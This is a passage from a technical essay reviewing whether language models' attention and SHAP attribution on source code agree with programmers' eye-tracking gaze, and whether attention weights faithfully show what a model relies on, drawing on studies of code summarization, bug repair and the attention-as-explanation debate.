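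The algorithm may itself be biased toward nearby tokens. If the weight on a token fell in proportion to its distance from the observer, regardless of content, two adjacent tokens would have a similarity of about 0.97 and two tokens nine places apart about 0.76. This simplified calculation assumes a long file and ignores the rescaling that makes weights sum to one, but it shows that tokens can have similar lists of observers even if the code is unrelated.

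Paltenghi and colleagues interpret their results more favorably. They think the position baseline does well because developers tend to read in linear stretches. They suggest that later layers predict eye movements less well because developers may not see the deeper meaning in those layers. They also think developers share a general sense of which places in a file are relevant to each other, and that large models reflect it. They conclude that attention could help a code editor recommend where to look next.

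The results support that practical use. Follow-up attention found a shared line in 6.5 percentage points more cases than position did, so its strongest predictions seem to contain information besides distance. That information could be a link between a call and its definition, or just a repeated name. None of the reported baselines combines closeness with identical tokens, which would be the obvious comparison. In either case, the information concerns which pieces of code go together, and an editor could use it even if nobody knows why the model gave a particular answer.

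### Layers are not moments in time

Follow-up attention compares neighboring layers because Paltenghi and colleagues see the sequence of layers as the way a model explores code "through time", like a developer's successive fixations. Layers do run in a fixed order, and each depends on the one before. However, a developer looks at one place at a time, while every token in a layer attends to many others at once, so the model has no single location to move away from.

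The information at each position also changes from layer to layer. As Wu and colleagues point out, from the second layer on, tokens attend to vectors that already include information from other tokens. A large weight on the position of `approx` in a late layer is therefore unlike a programmer's second look at the same word. Paltenghi and colleagues cite evidence that researchers can still trace a vector in a late layer to the token it started from, but that vector can also include information from other tokens.

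Layers and fixations also differ in number. CodeGen has 34 layers for every file, however hard the question, while a developer makes hundreds of fixations and can stop when the answer is clear. If layers corresponded to stages of exploration, discarding 32 of them should lose most of the path, but the first two predicted developers' gaze better than all 34. Repeating the analysis with the layers in random order would test the analogy directly. If the scores hardly changed, the order of the layers would have contributed little to them.

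Generating an answer is a more natural counterpart to time because a model produces one token after another, and each new token has its own attention weights over the code. A researcher could compare how those weights shift across the file from token to token with the order of a developer's fixations. Follow-up attention uses the generated tokens only as additional observers.

### Taking position out of a correlation

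A partial correlation estimates how strongly two maps agree once position is held constant. With $G$ for gaze, $A$ for attention and $P$ for position, ranked so that the top of the file is highest,

$$\rho_{GA \cdot P} = \frac{\rho_{GA} - \rho_{GP}\,\rho_{AP}}{\sqrt{(1 - \rho_{GP}^2)(1 - \rho_{AP}^2)}}$$

In a hypothetical example, a gaze map and an attention map correlate at 0.49, and position correlates at 0.6 with gaze and 0.7 with attention. Position alone would produce a correlation of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 between the maps. Controlling for position gives a partial correlation of (0.49 − 0.42) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.07 / 0.57, or about 0.12. Most of the apparent moderate agreement would come from both maps favoring the top of the file.

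This calculation can remove too little of the effect of position because it catches only a steady rise or fall, whereas attention is often strongest at both ends of the input. Programmers' gaze might follow the same pattern in files with a signature at the top and a question at the bottom. If both maps gave five lines the values 3, 2, 1, 2 and 3, neither would correlate with position, and the partial correlation would still be 1. A better baseline is the average gaze at each relative position in other files, with a separate average for attention. Matrices of movements between lines need a control for the distance between two lines rather than their place in the file.

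Controlling for position can also remove too much. Programmers often put important things first, so the correction discards some agreement about content. It also discards any positional pattern in what the model actually relies on, so a faithful map may score lower afterward. A partial correlation near zero therefore means that agreement with gaze gives no evidence about the attention map beyond what position on the page would give, not that the map is unfaithful.

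Researchers can check whether shared layout contributes to agreement, without a formula, by comparing programmers' gaze on one program with a model's attention on an unrelated program of similar length. Any correlation can't be due to gaze and attention both focusing on the same relevant code.

Changing the code's layout would separate position from content more directly. Java allows methods in any order within a class, so a researcher could move a method from the top of the file to the bottom without changing what the program does. A different group of programmers would read each version, and the model would process both. If gaze and attention both followed the method, they would be responding to its content. If both stayed at the top of the file, the original agreement would have come from position.

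## How the task given to each side changes the comparison

Code that is essential for naming a function can be irrelevant to repairing it, so where programmers look depends on their task. The code a model relies on may also depend on its task. If the programmer and the model have different tasks, the programmer's gaze map and the model's attention map can disagree even when both are accurate. Giving the programmer and the model the same hint can itself make the maps agree.

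### Summarizing, changing and debugging code

Eye-tracking studies differ on how much attention programmers give to a method's signature, the lines that give its name, inputs and return type. Rodeghero and colleagues (2014) asked ten developers to summarize Java methods and found that they focused most on the signature, then on calls to other methods, and then on control flow (conditions and loops). *Developer Reading Behavior While Summarizing Java Methods* reports a similar experiment with 18 developers and 63 methods, in which developers focused most on calls, then on control flow, and then on the signature.

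Both studies gave programmers much the same instruction, but in different settings. Rodeghero and colleagues showed each method on its own, with at most 22 lines and no scrolling. In the later study, developers worked in the Eclipse editor with the whole project open, on methods of up to 80 lines. The researchers suggest that someone who wants to step back from an isolated method can only look at the signature. Developers who could look elsewhere spent 5.8% of their time outside the method, not much less than the 9% to 10% they spent on the signature.

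Method length can't fully explain the different result, because novices in the later study looked at signatures less than bodies even in methods of 9 to 22 lines. The ranking also makes the preferences seem stronger than they were. Experts spent 9% of their time on signatures, which made up 10% of the methods, and 44% on calls, which made up 38%. After the researchers adjusted for the number of characters, the experts' extra time on calls was no longer significant.

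Developers who have to change a program may not need the signature. In *Tracing Software Developers' Eyes and Interactions for Change Tasks*, Kevic, Walters and colleagues (2015) gave 12 professionals and ten students three real bug reports for JabRef, a bibliography manager with about 38,000 lines of code. On average, the developers looked at 32% of the lines in each method they visited. In 319 of 688 cases they never looked at the signature, although it may sometimes have been off the screen, since the methods averaged 53 lines. In four methods that the researchers examined closely, an average of 104 of the 178 eye movements between lines linked lines that used the same variable.

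Developers also behaved differently within the same program depending on the bug report. They switched between methods of the same class about 104 times for a bug whose fix involved several classes, but 36 times for one that needed a change to a single method.

In *A Tale of Two Comprehensions?*, Karas, Bansal and colleagues (2024) had 27 students write summaries of some Java methods and rate existing summaries of others. The students averaged 95 fixations and 27 seconds on each method's code when writing, compared with 39 fixations and 12 seconds when rating. Even after the researchers adjusted for the larger totals, students looked at parameters about twice as often when writing as when rating, and at method calls more than twice as often. This fits what the students said they would put in a summary, since 18 of the 27 mentioned parameters or inputs.

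However, no method appeared in both conditions, and the breakdown by kind of code used only 15 methods. If the methods in the writing group had more parameters, the students would have fixated on parameters more often whatever the task. In both conditions, the students' eyes moved most often between the method declaration and the variable declarations, and 45% to 47% of their eye movements went back to earlier code.

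A programmer's gaze can change even when the instruction stays the same. Wallace, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Programmer Visual Attention During Context-Aware Code Summarization*, asked ten experienced Java programmers to summarize 40 pieces of code from five large projects over five one-hour sessions. As the study went on, the programmers read about 35% fewer words per session and reread 13% less code, but their summaries did not get worse. Presumably they had learned enough about the projects to read less. A model that receives each method in a separate prompt does not gain this experience, so how closely its attention matches a programmer's gaze could depend on which session the gaze came from.

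Programmers spread their gaze much more widely when searching for a bug than when repairing one at a known location. In *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs*, Smith, Wallace and colleagues (2025) gave 21 programmers bug reports for three large C programs, without saying where the bugs were. The programmers looked at more than 20 functions for a typical bug, but 75% of their fixations on functions fell on a quarter of those functions. Only 58% of all fixations were on code, and most of the rest were on the bug report.

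About 18% of the attempts identified the bug's exact location. Unsuccessful participants also looked at the buggy line but did not recognize the bug. Successful participants returned to the line or spent longer on it. A gaze map from an unsuccessful search can therefore show little attention to the buggy line, and a model whose attention map agrees with it may have missed the bug too.

These studies make it very likely that the task affects gaze, but none of them gave different people different questions about the same code. Paltenghi and colleagues' recordings come closer, because they cover three questions about each program. If viewing times correlated less between developers given different questions about a program than between those given the same one, the difference would directly estimate the question's effect.

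### Whether an attention map can respond to the instruction

A model's output can change completely with the instruction while its attention map hardly changes. In a model with a causal mask, this depends partly on where the instruction is. If the instruction comes after the code, the attention weights between code tokens are the same for every instruction.

Suppose a prompt has 300 code tokens followed by a 30-token question, and the model writes a 70-token answer. For a token in the middle of the code, a map that averages over later tokens includes weights from 150 code tokens, 30 question tokens and 70 answer tokens. The code tokens come before the question, so changing the question can't affect their weights, which make up 60% of those in the average. For the first code token, the figure is 75%.

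Paltenghi and colleagues put their questions at the bottom of the file and used this kind of average, so the question could have only a limited effect on their attention maps. The developers also saw the question at the bottom, but they could go back and reread the code with it in mind. Putting the question before the code would let every weight on the code depend on it. Alternatively, researchers could count only the weights from the answer tokens.

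The required form of the answer can also change the map. Suppose a model repairs the square-root function, which has 49 tokens, 14 of them on the buggy `while` line. As it writes each token, it puts 60% of its attention on the token it is copying and spreads the other 40% evenly over the function. If the prompt asks for the whole function, the buggy line receives an average of 29% of the attention, which matches its share of the tokens (14/49). If the prompt asks only for a replacement line, that figure rises to 71% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.29). Both figures ignore the new tokens in the repair. The model could make the same repair for the same reasons in both cases, but only the second map would suggest that it had concentrated on the bug.

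Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, can change any attention weight because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys. Su and McMillan fine-tuned a small language model called jam separately on gaze from programmers summarizing Java and from programmers finding bugs in C. The resulting attention matched programmers' gaze better for summarizing than for finding bugs. But the languages and participants differed as well as the tasks, and jam has separate Java and C versions, so the two fine-tuning runs probably started from different models. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can move attention toward the gaze recorded for a task, but not that training a model only to find bugs would make its attention resemble the gaze of programmers doing so.

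### When the programmer and the model do different work

A programmer and a model given the same code may still be doing different tasks. People who rate a summary look at the code less than half as much as people who write one, so raters' gaze is a poor standard for a model that writes summaries. Method naming has a similar problem if people choose from a list, because they can stop reading as soon as one name fits, while a model that generates the name has to find or invent the words.

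The two sides may also have different information. Huber and colleagues' editor showed developers a description of what each algorithm should do, but SequenceR and Recoder take only code as input. A developer who knows that the function should return a square root can see that the test needs the square of `approx`. A model without the description has to infer the function's purpose from its name or the averaging formula, so it could reasonably give these more weight than the developer does. In other comparisons the model has more information, such as a prompt with instructions and worked examples that the programmer never sees. If the prompt gives the model a fact that the programmer has to find in the code, their maps of the code should differ.

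The period each map covers is harder to match. Smith and colleagues allowed up to 30 minutes per bug, so a gaze map of a session combines searching, reading, checking and rereading code, while an attention map may cover only the writing of one output. In Huber and colleagues' study, developers did little editing until the last quarter of a session, but they moved between the buggy line and the rest of the code throughout.

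Averaging over a session can therefore combine activities that happened at different times. For example, a developer might give the buggy line 25% of their attention while reading, in the first three quarters of the session, and 72% while editing, in the last quarter. The average would be 37%, about what Huber and colleagues found. SequenceR's 67% would be far from that average but close to the developer's figure for editing. Comparing the model with each phase separately would show whether it differs from developers in how it repairs code or only in having no separate reading phase. Models that write out their reasoning before answering may allow a closer match, because researchers can extract one attention map from the reasoning and another from the final repair.

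All of these mismatches can lower agreement without making the attention map less faithful.

### When both sides get the same hint

A shared hint raises the agreement between developers and models. Huber and colleagues told the developers and both models which line was buggy, so the hint alone could direct their attention to that line before they had identified the bug.

McCabe, Niehorster and Söderberg (2023), in *Influencing Attention In Code Reading*, tested how much highlighting affects gaze. They showed 15 novices eight short Java programs that would not compile, each with an error outlined in red. For each person, half of the programs also had highlighting on lines that the compiler had considered in detecting the error. Each program appeared with highlighting for about half of the participants, so differences between programs can't explain the result.

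Participants looked more often at the highlighted lines and stayed on them about 80 milliseconds longer per visit, but they were not significantly more accurate or faster at explaining and fixing the errors. With only 15 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, it shows that a visual cue can change a gaze map without clearly changing how well people understand the code.

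The effect on a correlation can be large. If two maps of the square-root function both rank the 14 tokens of the `while` line above the other 35 but are otherwise random, their expected Spearman correlation is about 0.61. That is higher than the average correlation between two developers in Huber and colleagues' study, although the maps contain no information about which part of the line is wrong or which other lines help explain the bug.

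The wording of the task can also contain cues. Two of the three bug reports in Kevic and colleagues' study contained concrete hints about which code might be relevant. The researchers ranked the methods each developer visited by gaze time and, separately, by how often the developer interacted with them in the editor. The top five methods in the two rankings overlapped by about 71% for the reports with hints and 52% for the report without. The report without hints also required a wider search, so the hints may not be the only reason for the difference. But if hints can make two records of one person's work more similar, they can presumably also increase the agreement between a person and a model that read the same report.

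A model's attention to a marked line may still be faithful, since a model that has to replace that line probably depends on it. A developer who is allowed to edit only that line also has good reason to study it. The attention and gaze maps can therefore both be accurate, but their agreement may show only that both sides followed the same instruction.

Leaving the marked line out of the correlation is a simple check. In the example with two random maps, doing so would reduce the expected correlation to zero. Removing the cue from the experiment would be a stronger test, but it would change the task from repairing a bug to finding and repairing one. Smith and colleagues' results suggest that many participants would then fail, at least in large programs.

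### Naming and repairing the square-root function

Suppose researchers hide the name of the square-root function and ask one group of programmers to name it and another to fix it. The first group would probably concentrate on the averaging formula, which identifies the method of computing a square root, since the loop condition only determines when to stop. The second group would concentrate on the loop condition and use the formula to work out what the condition should be.

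The table uses invented ranks to order six pieces of the function from most to least attention. The attention map is the same for both tasks, which could happen if the instruction comes after the code and the researchers use only the weights between code tokens.

| Piece of code | Gaze when naming | Gaze when repairing | Attention map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters `x` and `epsilon` | 2 | 5 | 1 |
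| First guess | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| `x - approx` | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| `> epsilon` | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Averaging formula | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| `return approx` | 3 | 6 | 4 |

The same attention map has a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with programmers' gaze during the naming task and −0.31 during the repair task, so the difference comes entirely from the programmers. A researcher who ran only the naming task might conclude that the model attends much as programmers do, while one who ran only the repair task would conclude the opposite.

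A faithful map should change between tasks if and only if the model's reliance on parts of the code changes. Suppose that replacing the minus sign in `x - approx` with a placeholder lowers the probability of the correct repair from 0.60 to 0.10 but leaves the probability of the name `sqrt` at 0.80. A faithful map would give the minus sign a lot of weight for the repair and little for the name. A map that stays the same for both tasks can't be faithful for both, even if it closely matches where people look when naming the function.

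Alternatively, the model may recognize a familiar algorithm from the averaging formula and reproduce the usual loop condition from its training data. It would then rely on much the same parts of the code for both tasks. The fixed map could be faithful in both cases, and its disagreement with people repairing the function would reflect a real difference in how they and the model arrive at the fix.

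Researchers can test this by measuring what the model relies on under each instruction and comparing the change with the change in the attention map. Unlike a comparison for a single task, this largely removes any extra weight the map gives to identifiers or early tokens equally under both instructions. The remaining difference between the maps reflects the change of task and should match the change in what the model relied on.

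## Whether models rely on the code that programmers look at

Agreement with gaze supports an attention map's faithfulness only if the model relies on the code that programmers look at. Researchers can test this by changing the input and recording how the output changes.

### How SHAP measures reliance

The simplest perturbation method deletes one piece of code at a time, but it fails when two pieces do the same job. Suppose a detector gives a function a 0.90 probability of being safe if the function checks a length at least once, and 0.20 if it never does. If a function has two checks, deleting either one leaves the probability at 0.90, so both checks score zero even though deleting both would lower the probability to 0.20.

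SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, instead starts with all the pieces hidden and reveals them one by one. The first check raises the probability by 0.70 if it appears before the second, and by nothing if it appears after. Averaging over the two orders gives each check a score of 0.35. In general, the score of piece $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

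Here $F$ is the set of all pieces, $S$ is a set of pieces that does not include $i$, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the pieces in $S$ are visible. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the pieces in $S$ come before $i$. This average is called a Shapley value, and in game theory it is used to divide a team's winnings among its members. The scores add up to the output with everything visible minus the output with everything hidden, which is 0.70 in the example.

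The 49 tokens of the square-root function have about 563 trillion subsets, so in practice SHAP tries only a sample. Another solution is to score larger pieces of code. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) split a function into its declaration and its top-level statements. In their example, an input with 200 tokens has only eight such pieces, which have 256 subsets. However, the scores are less detailed. In the square-root function, the whole loop would be one piece, so the faulty condition and the averaging formula would share a score.

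### Hidden tokens and unnatural code

A language model can't process a gap, so something has to replace a hidden token. According to its documentation, SHAP inserts the model's own mask token, or three dots if the model doesn't have one. It can also merge a run of hidden tokens into a single mask. With three dots, hiding the minus sign in `x - approx` might give `x ... approx`, which is not valid Java in a loop condition.

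Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why this matters with an imagined model that learned to classify single words as positive or negative. Hiding the word leaves only a mask token, which never occurred in the training data, so the model's output for it depends largely on accidents such as the model's random starting values. Every importance score is a difference from that output. Hase and colleagues recommend hiding random tokens during training, which lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. But researchers can't retrain a closed model such as GPT-4, and if they retrain an open one, the scores describe a slightly different model.

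*Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021) requires the altered program to be "natural", meaning that it could have come from the same source as the original. It argues that otherwise a changed prediction may show only that the model is fragile. But natural replacements usually change what the program does. Replacing the minus sign with a plus sign gives ordinary code with a different bug, and a good repair model might respond to the new bug. A reliance score therefore always depends on what replaced the original code.

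SHAP's scores can depend heavily on how the method is set up. *Text to Text Explanation*, one of SHAP's own worked examples, applies it twice to the same model and the same news article about Welsh rugby. The first run uses the model's own output probabilities. The second treats the model as a black box, approximates those probabilities with a separate scoring procedure, and hides text by replacing it with three dots. A sentence about three players who had moved to a French club scores close to zero for the first word of the summary in the first run, but highest of all in the second.

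### Gaze and reliance on 68 Java methods

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison between the code programmers look at and the code models rely on. They used eye-tracking recordings of 27 programmers, who each wrote summaries of 24 or 25 Java methods. The 671 recordings cover 68 methods, so about ten people read each method. The researchers averaged these readers' fixations on each token.

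Six language models summarized the same methods: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5 with two human-written summaries as examples, StarCoder, Code Llama, and NeuralCodeSum, an early transformer for this task. Li and colleagues used SHAP to estimate how much each code token affected each summary token. They added up the absolute values over the summary to get one score per code token, then compared the ranking of tokens with the programmers' gaze.

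| Maps compared | Methods with a significant correlation | Mean Spearman correlation on those methods |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze duration and fixation count | 100% | 0.88 |
| Two models | 85% | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Gaze and a model | at most 22% | −0.33 to 0.01 |

The averages include only the significant cases, and the same filter distorted Huber and colleagues' figures. The significant correlations between gaze and models were mostly near 0.5 or −0.5. Li and colleagues infer that the relationship varies greatly from method to method, but the filter removes weak correlations, so it would leave a gap around zero whether or not the relationship varied that much.

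If every token were independent, unrelated maps would correlate significantly in 5% of methods, or about three of the 68. The highest count here is about 15. But neighboring tokens are not independent, because a reader who lingers on one tends to look at the next, and SHAP often gives a whole phrase one score. If 30 tokens behaved like 15 independent ones, roughly 18% of unrelated pairs, or about 12 of the 68, would correlate significantly. Some of these correlations would be positive and others negative, so the results are compatible with no relationship.

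Noise in the gaze data probably doesn't explain the missing correlation. If two readers' gaze maps correlate at 0.4, which is typical when programmers summarize Java, the average of ten readers' maps correlates with their shared pattern at about 0.93. A difference in how the gaze and model maps were calculated may have lowered the correlation somewhat. Li and colleagues averaged the model's scores over the fragments of a split name, while gaze adds up over the whole name, so length raises a name's score only in the gaze map.

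Compared with where programmers looked, the models' summaries also depended more on comments, return values, literals and assignments, and less on method calls and variables defined elsewhere. Relying on comments makes sense for writing summaries, since a comment may already describe what the method does.

Agreement with gaze did not predict better summaries. An expert rated each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and readability, and the correlations between these ratings and agreement ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. However, this test also used only the significant cases. The reported correlations and p-values imply a sample of about 48 of the 408 combinations of model and method. A test of that size rules out a strong link, but it would miss a true correlation of 0.3 nearly half the time.

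### A poor measure or a different strategy

Li and colleagues offer two main interpretations of their negative result. SHAP may be a poor measure of what the models relied on, or the models may process code differently from people.

Their argument against SHAP is that its scores don't resemble human focus. This assumes that models rely on the code programmers look at, which the comparison was supposed to test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods like SHAP, treats faithfulness as a matter of what the model does, "as opposed to what a human would do", so a mismatch with programmers' gaze can't count against SHAP.

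One better reason to doubt the scores is that they combine two models' behavior. Li and colleagues treated every model as a black box, using a SHAP tool called TeacherForcing. According to SHAP's documentation, the tool needs a second language model when used this way. SHAP hides part of the code, the model under study writes a new summary, and the second model estimates how likely the original summary is, given the new one.

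This procedure could also explain some of the agreement between the six models, which Li and colleagues attribute to the models' shared transformer architecture. If the same second model scored all the summaries, and SHAP grouped the code into similar phrases each time, the maps would tend to agree even if the models relied on different code. StarCoder and Code Llama are open, so researchers could repeat the analysis with those models' own probabilities and check whether the maps still agree.

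Vitale and colleagues tested a related method by inserting nonsense into the input, such as a sentence about zebras in a request for a sorting function. They kept only the cases in which the output stayed exactly the same, and the method assigned the nonsense almost no importance. This is reassuring evidence that the method seldom credits irrelevant text, though the test was easy because they had already selected sentences that made no difference. It doesn't show whether the method finds all the relevant code.

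The evidence doesn't show which interpretation is right. The models' emphasis on comments and literals suggests a real difference in strategy, but that emphasis was measured with the same scores. Li and colleagues' result is best read as a failure to find a link between gaze and reliance, not as proof that none exists.

### Words that programmers mark as important

Kou and colleagues compared models' reliance with programmers' explicit judgements on a much larger set of tasks. They used 1,138 short English descriptions of Python functions, from which models had to write the code. Two programmers marked the words they considered essential, about seven of the 30 in an average description, and resolved their disagreements. A third checked 164 descriptions.

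These labels record which words the programmers deliberately marked, not where they looked. The programmers had first agreed on four types: data types, operations, conditions and properties. The words also describe a program that does not exist yet, so the study provides little direct evidence about which parts of existing code a model relies on.

Kou and colleagues applied twelve methods to five open models. Six of the methods use attention weights, four use gradients, and two use perturbation. The perturbation methods are SHAP and BERT masking, which replaces each word with a likely alternative from the language model BERT and measures how much the generated code changes. Only these two methods could be used on GPT-4. For the five open models, the table shows the average agreement between the labels and the best or most familiar methods.

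| Method | F1, top 5 words | F1, top 10 words | Krippendorff's alpha, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT masking | 45.7% | 51.4% | 0.26 |
| Gradient times input, while generating | 38.3% | 47.9% | 0.31 |
| Attention in the last layer, while generating | 30.9% | 47.2% | 0.27 |
| SHAP | 30.6% | 41.5% | 0.18 |

Kou and colleagues conclude that BERT masking agrees best with programmers. It has the highest F1, which combines the share of selected words that programmers had marked with the share of marked words that the method selected. But chance alone can produce a fairly high F1 when descriptions are short. "Write a python function to find nth bell number" has only nine words, so a method that selects the top ten has to select them all. For a description of 15 words with five marked, choosing ten at random gives an average F1 of 44%. Two of the other methods in the table do at least as well as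 BERT masking for the top ten words when agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance.

High agreement with the labels did not mean that a model wrote good code. The highest score, an F1 of 61% for the top ten, came from the attention weights of CodeParrot, which solved 3.6% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 67%, but it agreed with the labels less than any other model when agreement was measured by BERT masking. Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models may have developed their own way of reasoning. The SHAP results don't support this, since by that measure GPT-4 agreed with the labels slightly more than the other models did. GPT-4 may instead be better at guessing what a description means after one word changes, which would make the scores for single words small and their ranking erratic.

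Kou and colleagues also examined 211 incorrect programs and judged that the BERT masking scores could explain 57 of them, or 27%. But in 25 of those 57, the model had given weight to the right word and got its meaning wrong, as when it wrote a factorial function for the "bell number" task. The model seemed to give too little weight to an important word in only 32 of the 211 cases. Without the same analysis of correct programs, we can't tell how often models do this and still write a correct program.

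Twenty-two students rated highlights for eight tasks. On a seven-point scale, they gave SHAP 5.13 for matching their own attention, a gradient method 4.59 and attention weights 3.62. They also preferred SHAP as an explanation of why the model had succeeded or failed. These ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness, and they conflict with the programmers' labels. For the same model, SHAP's top ten had an F1 of 41% against those labels, while the gradient method's had 49%.

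### Bug reports and successful repairs

*How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?* (Ehsani, Manotas and colleagues, 2026) studied more recent models on 319 real bugs from Python and Java projects. Each model received the faulty function and the bug report, then wrote a repair. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 65% of the bugs, gpt-oss-20b 52% and Qwen3-32B 41%. The researchers hid parts of the report and measured how much the repair changed. They call the resulting scores "attention", but the scores measure how much the model relied on each part of the report and aren't based on attention weights.

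For all three models, successful repairs depended more than failed ones on the section that describes the bug. A randomly chosen success had a higher score for that section than a randomly chosen failure about 75% to 77% of the time. Failures depended more on version information, although this difference was not significant for gpt-oss-20b. But the scores are shares of a total, and the reports had only 2.4 sections on average. A description that is the only section in its report gets the full 100 points if hiding it has any effect, so the number of sections could account for part of the difference.

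A finer analysis, mainly of Qwen3-32B, hid single sentences and code fragments. Several components affected the repair in 117 cases, and a single one dominated in 138. Repairs that depended on several components were more often correct, but the reported odds ratio of 2.07 does not fit the reported p-value of about $4 \times 10^{-15}$. With 130 successes among 319 bugs, an odds ratio of 2.07 would give a p-value of around 0.003, and a p-value as small as the reported one would require an odds ratio of about 7. The size of the effect is therefore unclear, though its direction is clear. Ehsani and colleagues may have rescaled the variables before calculating the ratio.

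Four experienced developers annotated 100 of the reports, 25 each, for comparison with Qwen3-32B. They rated the importance of every section from 1 to 5 and marked key phrases. The model's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.60 for successful repairs and 0.34 for failures ($p = 0.036$). The section the model scored highest was also the developer's first choice in 57% of successes and 33% of failures.

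The gap between 0.60 and 0.34 is less impressive given how few sections the reports have. If every report had two sections, each rank correlation would be either 1 or −1, and these averages would mean that the model and the developer agreed on the order in 80% of the successes and 67% of the failures.

Ehsani and colleagues controlled for bug difficulty when they analyzed sentences and fragments, and the odds ratio fell only from 2.07 to 2.00. They did not apply this control to the comparison with developers. Difficulty labels would also not reflect how clearly people wrote the reports. The paper opens with two bugs in the same function that needed the same fix. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, repaired the bug whose report named the error and gave an example, but failed on the one with a vaguer report. A clear report makes it easy for a developer to pick out the key section and for a model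 to write the repair, so it could lead to both agreement between the model and developers and a successful repair.

### Other routes to a correct answer

Of these three studies, only the one by Li and colleagues compares where programmers look with what the model relies on in the same code, and it found no reliable relationship. The other two compare the model's reliance with what programmers judge important in English descriptions and bug reports, and they found partial agreement that depends on the method and the outcome. The three studies don't support the assumption that a model relies on the code programmers look at, so a match between gaze and attention is very weak evidence that attention explains the model faithfully.

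A model can reach a correct answer without using the code that a person would study. *WheaCha* (2021) describes a network that predicted the method name `addItem` from the fragment `mItems.add();` alone. A programmer would probably read the rest of the method to check that it did nothing else, but the network only had to produce a likely name.

Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, searched for small sets of tokens that were enough for a model to make its prediction. They started with an empty input and repeatedly added the token that most raised the probability of the prediction. They first trained the models on inputs with missing tokens, so partial code was more familiar to them than in most perturbation tests. A small code-completion model relied on indentation and punctuation far more than on conditions. The tokens selected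 for it overlapped very little with the explanations of 37 participants, at 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.306 for a second model, which wrote tests. Both models are small and old, so larger ones may depend less on these surface cues.

Models can also draw on what they learned in training. In 64 of Ehsani and colleagues' 319 cases, hiding any one component of the bug report left Qwen3-32B's repair unchanged, and these repairs were neither more nor less successful than the others. Sometimes the report may have contained the same information twice. In other cases the faulty function may have been enough, or the model may have seen the fix in training, since the bugs come from public GitHub projects.

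## Whether attention weights show what a model relies on

To test whether a model relies on the tokens that an attention map highlights, researchers can delete those tokens or change the attention weights, and see what happens to the output. These tests do not require eye-tracking data. Most of them used English text, and the earliest used older networks instead of transformers.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

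In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that classify texts, answer questions, and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most were LSTMs, which read a text word by word and produce a vector $h_t$ for each position. A single attention layer then gives each position a weight $\alpha_t$ and computes the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$, from which the network derives its output. Because each word has only one attention weight, researchers don't have to choose a method for extracting the weights.

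Jain and Wallace compared the weights with two measures of how much the model relies on a word: how much the output changed when they removed the word, and the gradient, which estimates how sensitive the output is to it. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that usually gives lower values than Spearman's ρ. The table shows some of their averages. Ranges cover the two possible answers, and the last column is for a simpler network in which each vector depends on only one word.

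| Task | Attention and word removal | Attention and gradient | Attention and gradient, simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.30–0.31 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Forum posts, hockey or baseball | 0.05–0.14 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.44 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN news stories | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Noise probably doesn't explain the low values for LSTMs, because on almost every task the two measures of reliance agreed with each other considerably better than they did with attention. Jain and Wallace suspect that the values are low because an LSTM's vector for one word can contain information from the whole text, so a large weight on that position need not mean that the word itself mattered. The last column supports this explanation.

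Jain and Wallace also changed the weights of trained networks. One LSTM gave a film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with much of its attention on the word "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasized "was" and still produced 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Mixing could explain this too. If the vectors at three positions would give probabilities of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 on their own, any weighted average of them gives a probability between 0.010 and 0.012, whichever word has the largest weight.

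Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention weights show which vectors matter to the attention layer, regardless of what those vectors contain. In networks that classify documents by weighting their sentences, they set the largest weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one. This changed the classification in only about 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset.

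That is weak evidence against attention, since a document about sports may reveal its topic in several sentences. In a second, more informative experiment, Serrano and Smith removed vectors in order of attention weight until the classification changed, then repeated this with an order based on gradients. The same redundancy affects both orders, but in 10 of 16 networks the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of the documents. The attention order usually needed fewer removals than a random one. They conclude that attention predicts importance "noisily".

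Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but not their experiments with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. An average film review in their data has 179 words and the output is a single number, so the weights can change in many ways without changing the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to reproduce the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the originals. They succeeded, but the resulting weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found.

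Fixing all attention weights to be equal tests whether a network needs attention at all. This lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes medical notes, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball forum posts. The forum posts, where attention and reliance agreed least, are therefore a poor test of whether attention shows what a model relies on. But unneeded attention can't explain all the low correlations between attention and reliance, because LSTMs also had modest correlations on the medical notes, where attention helped.

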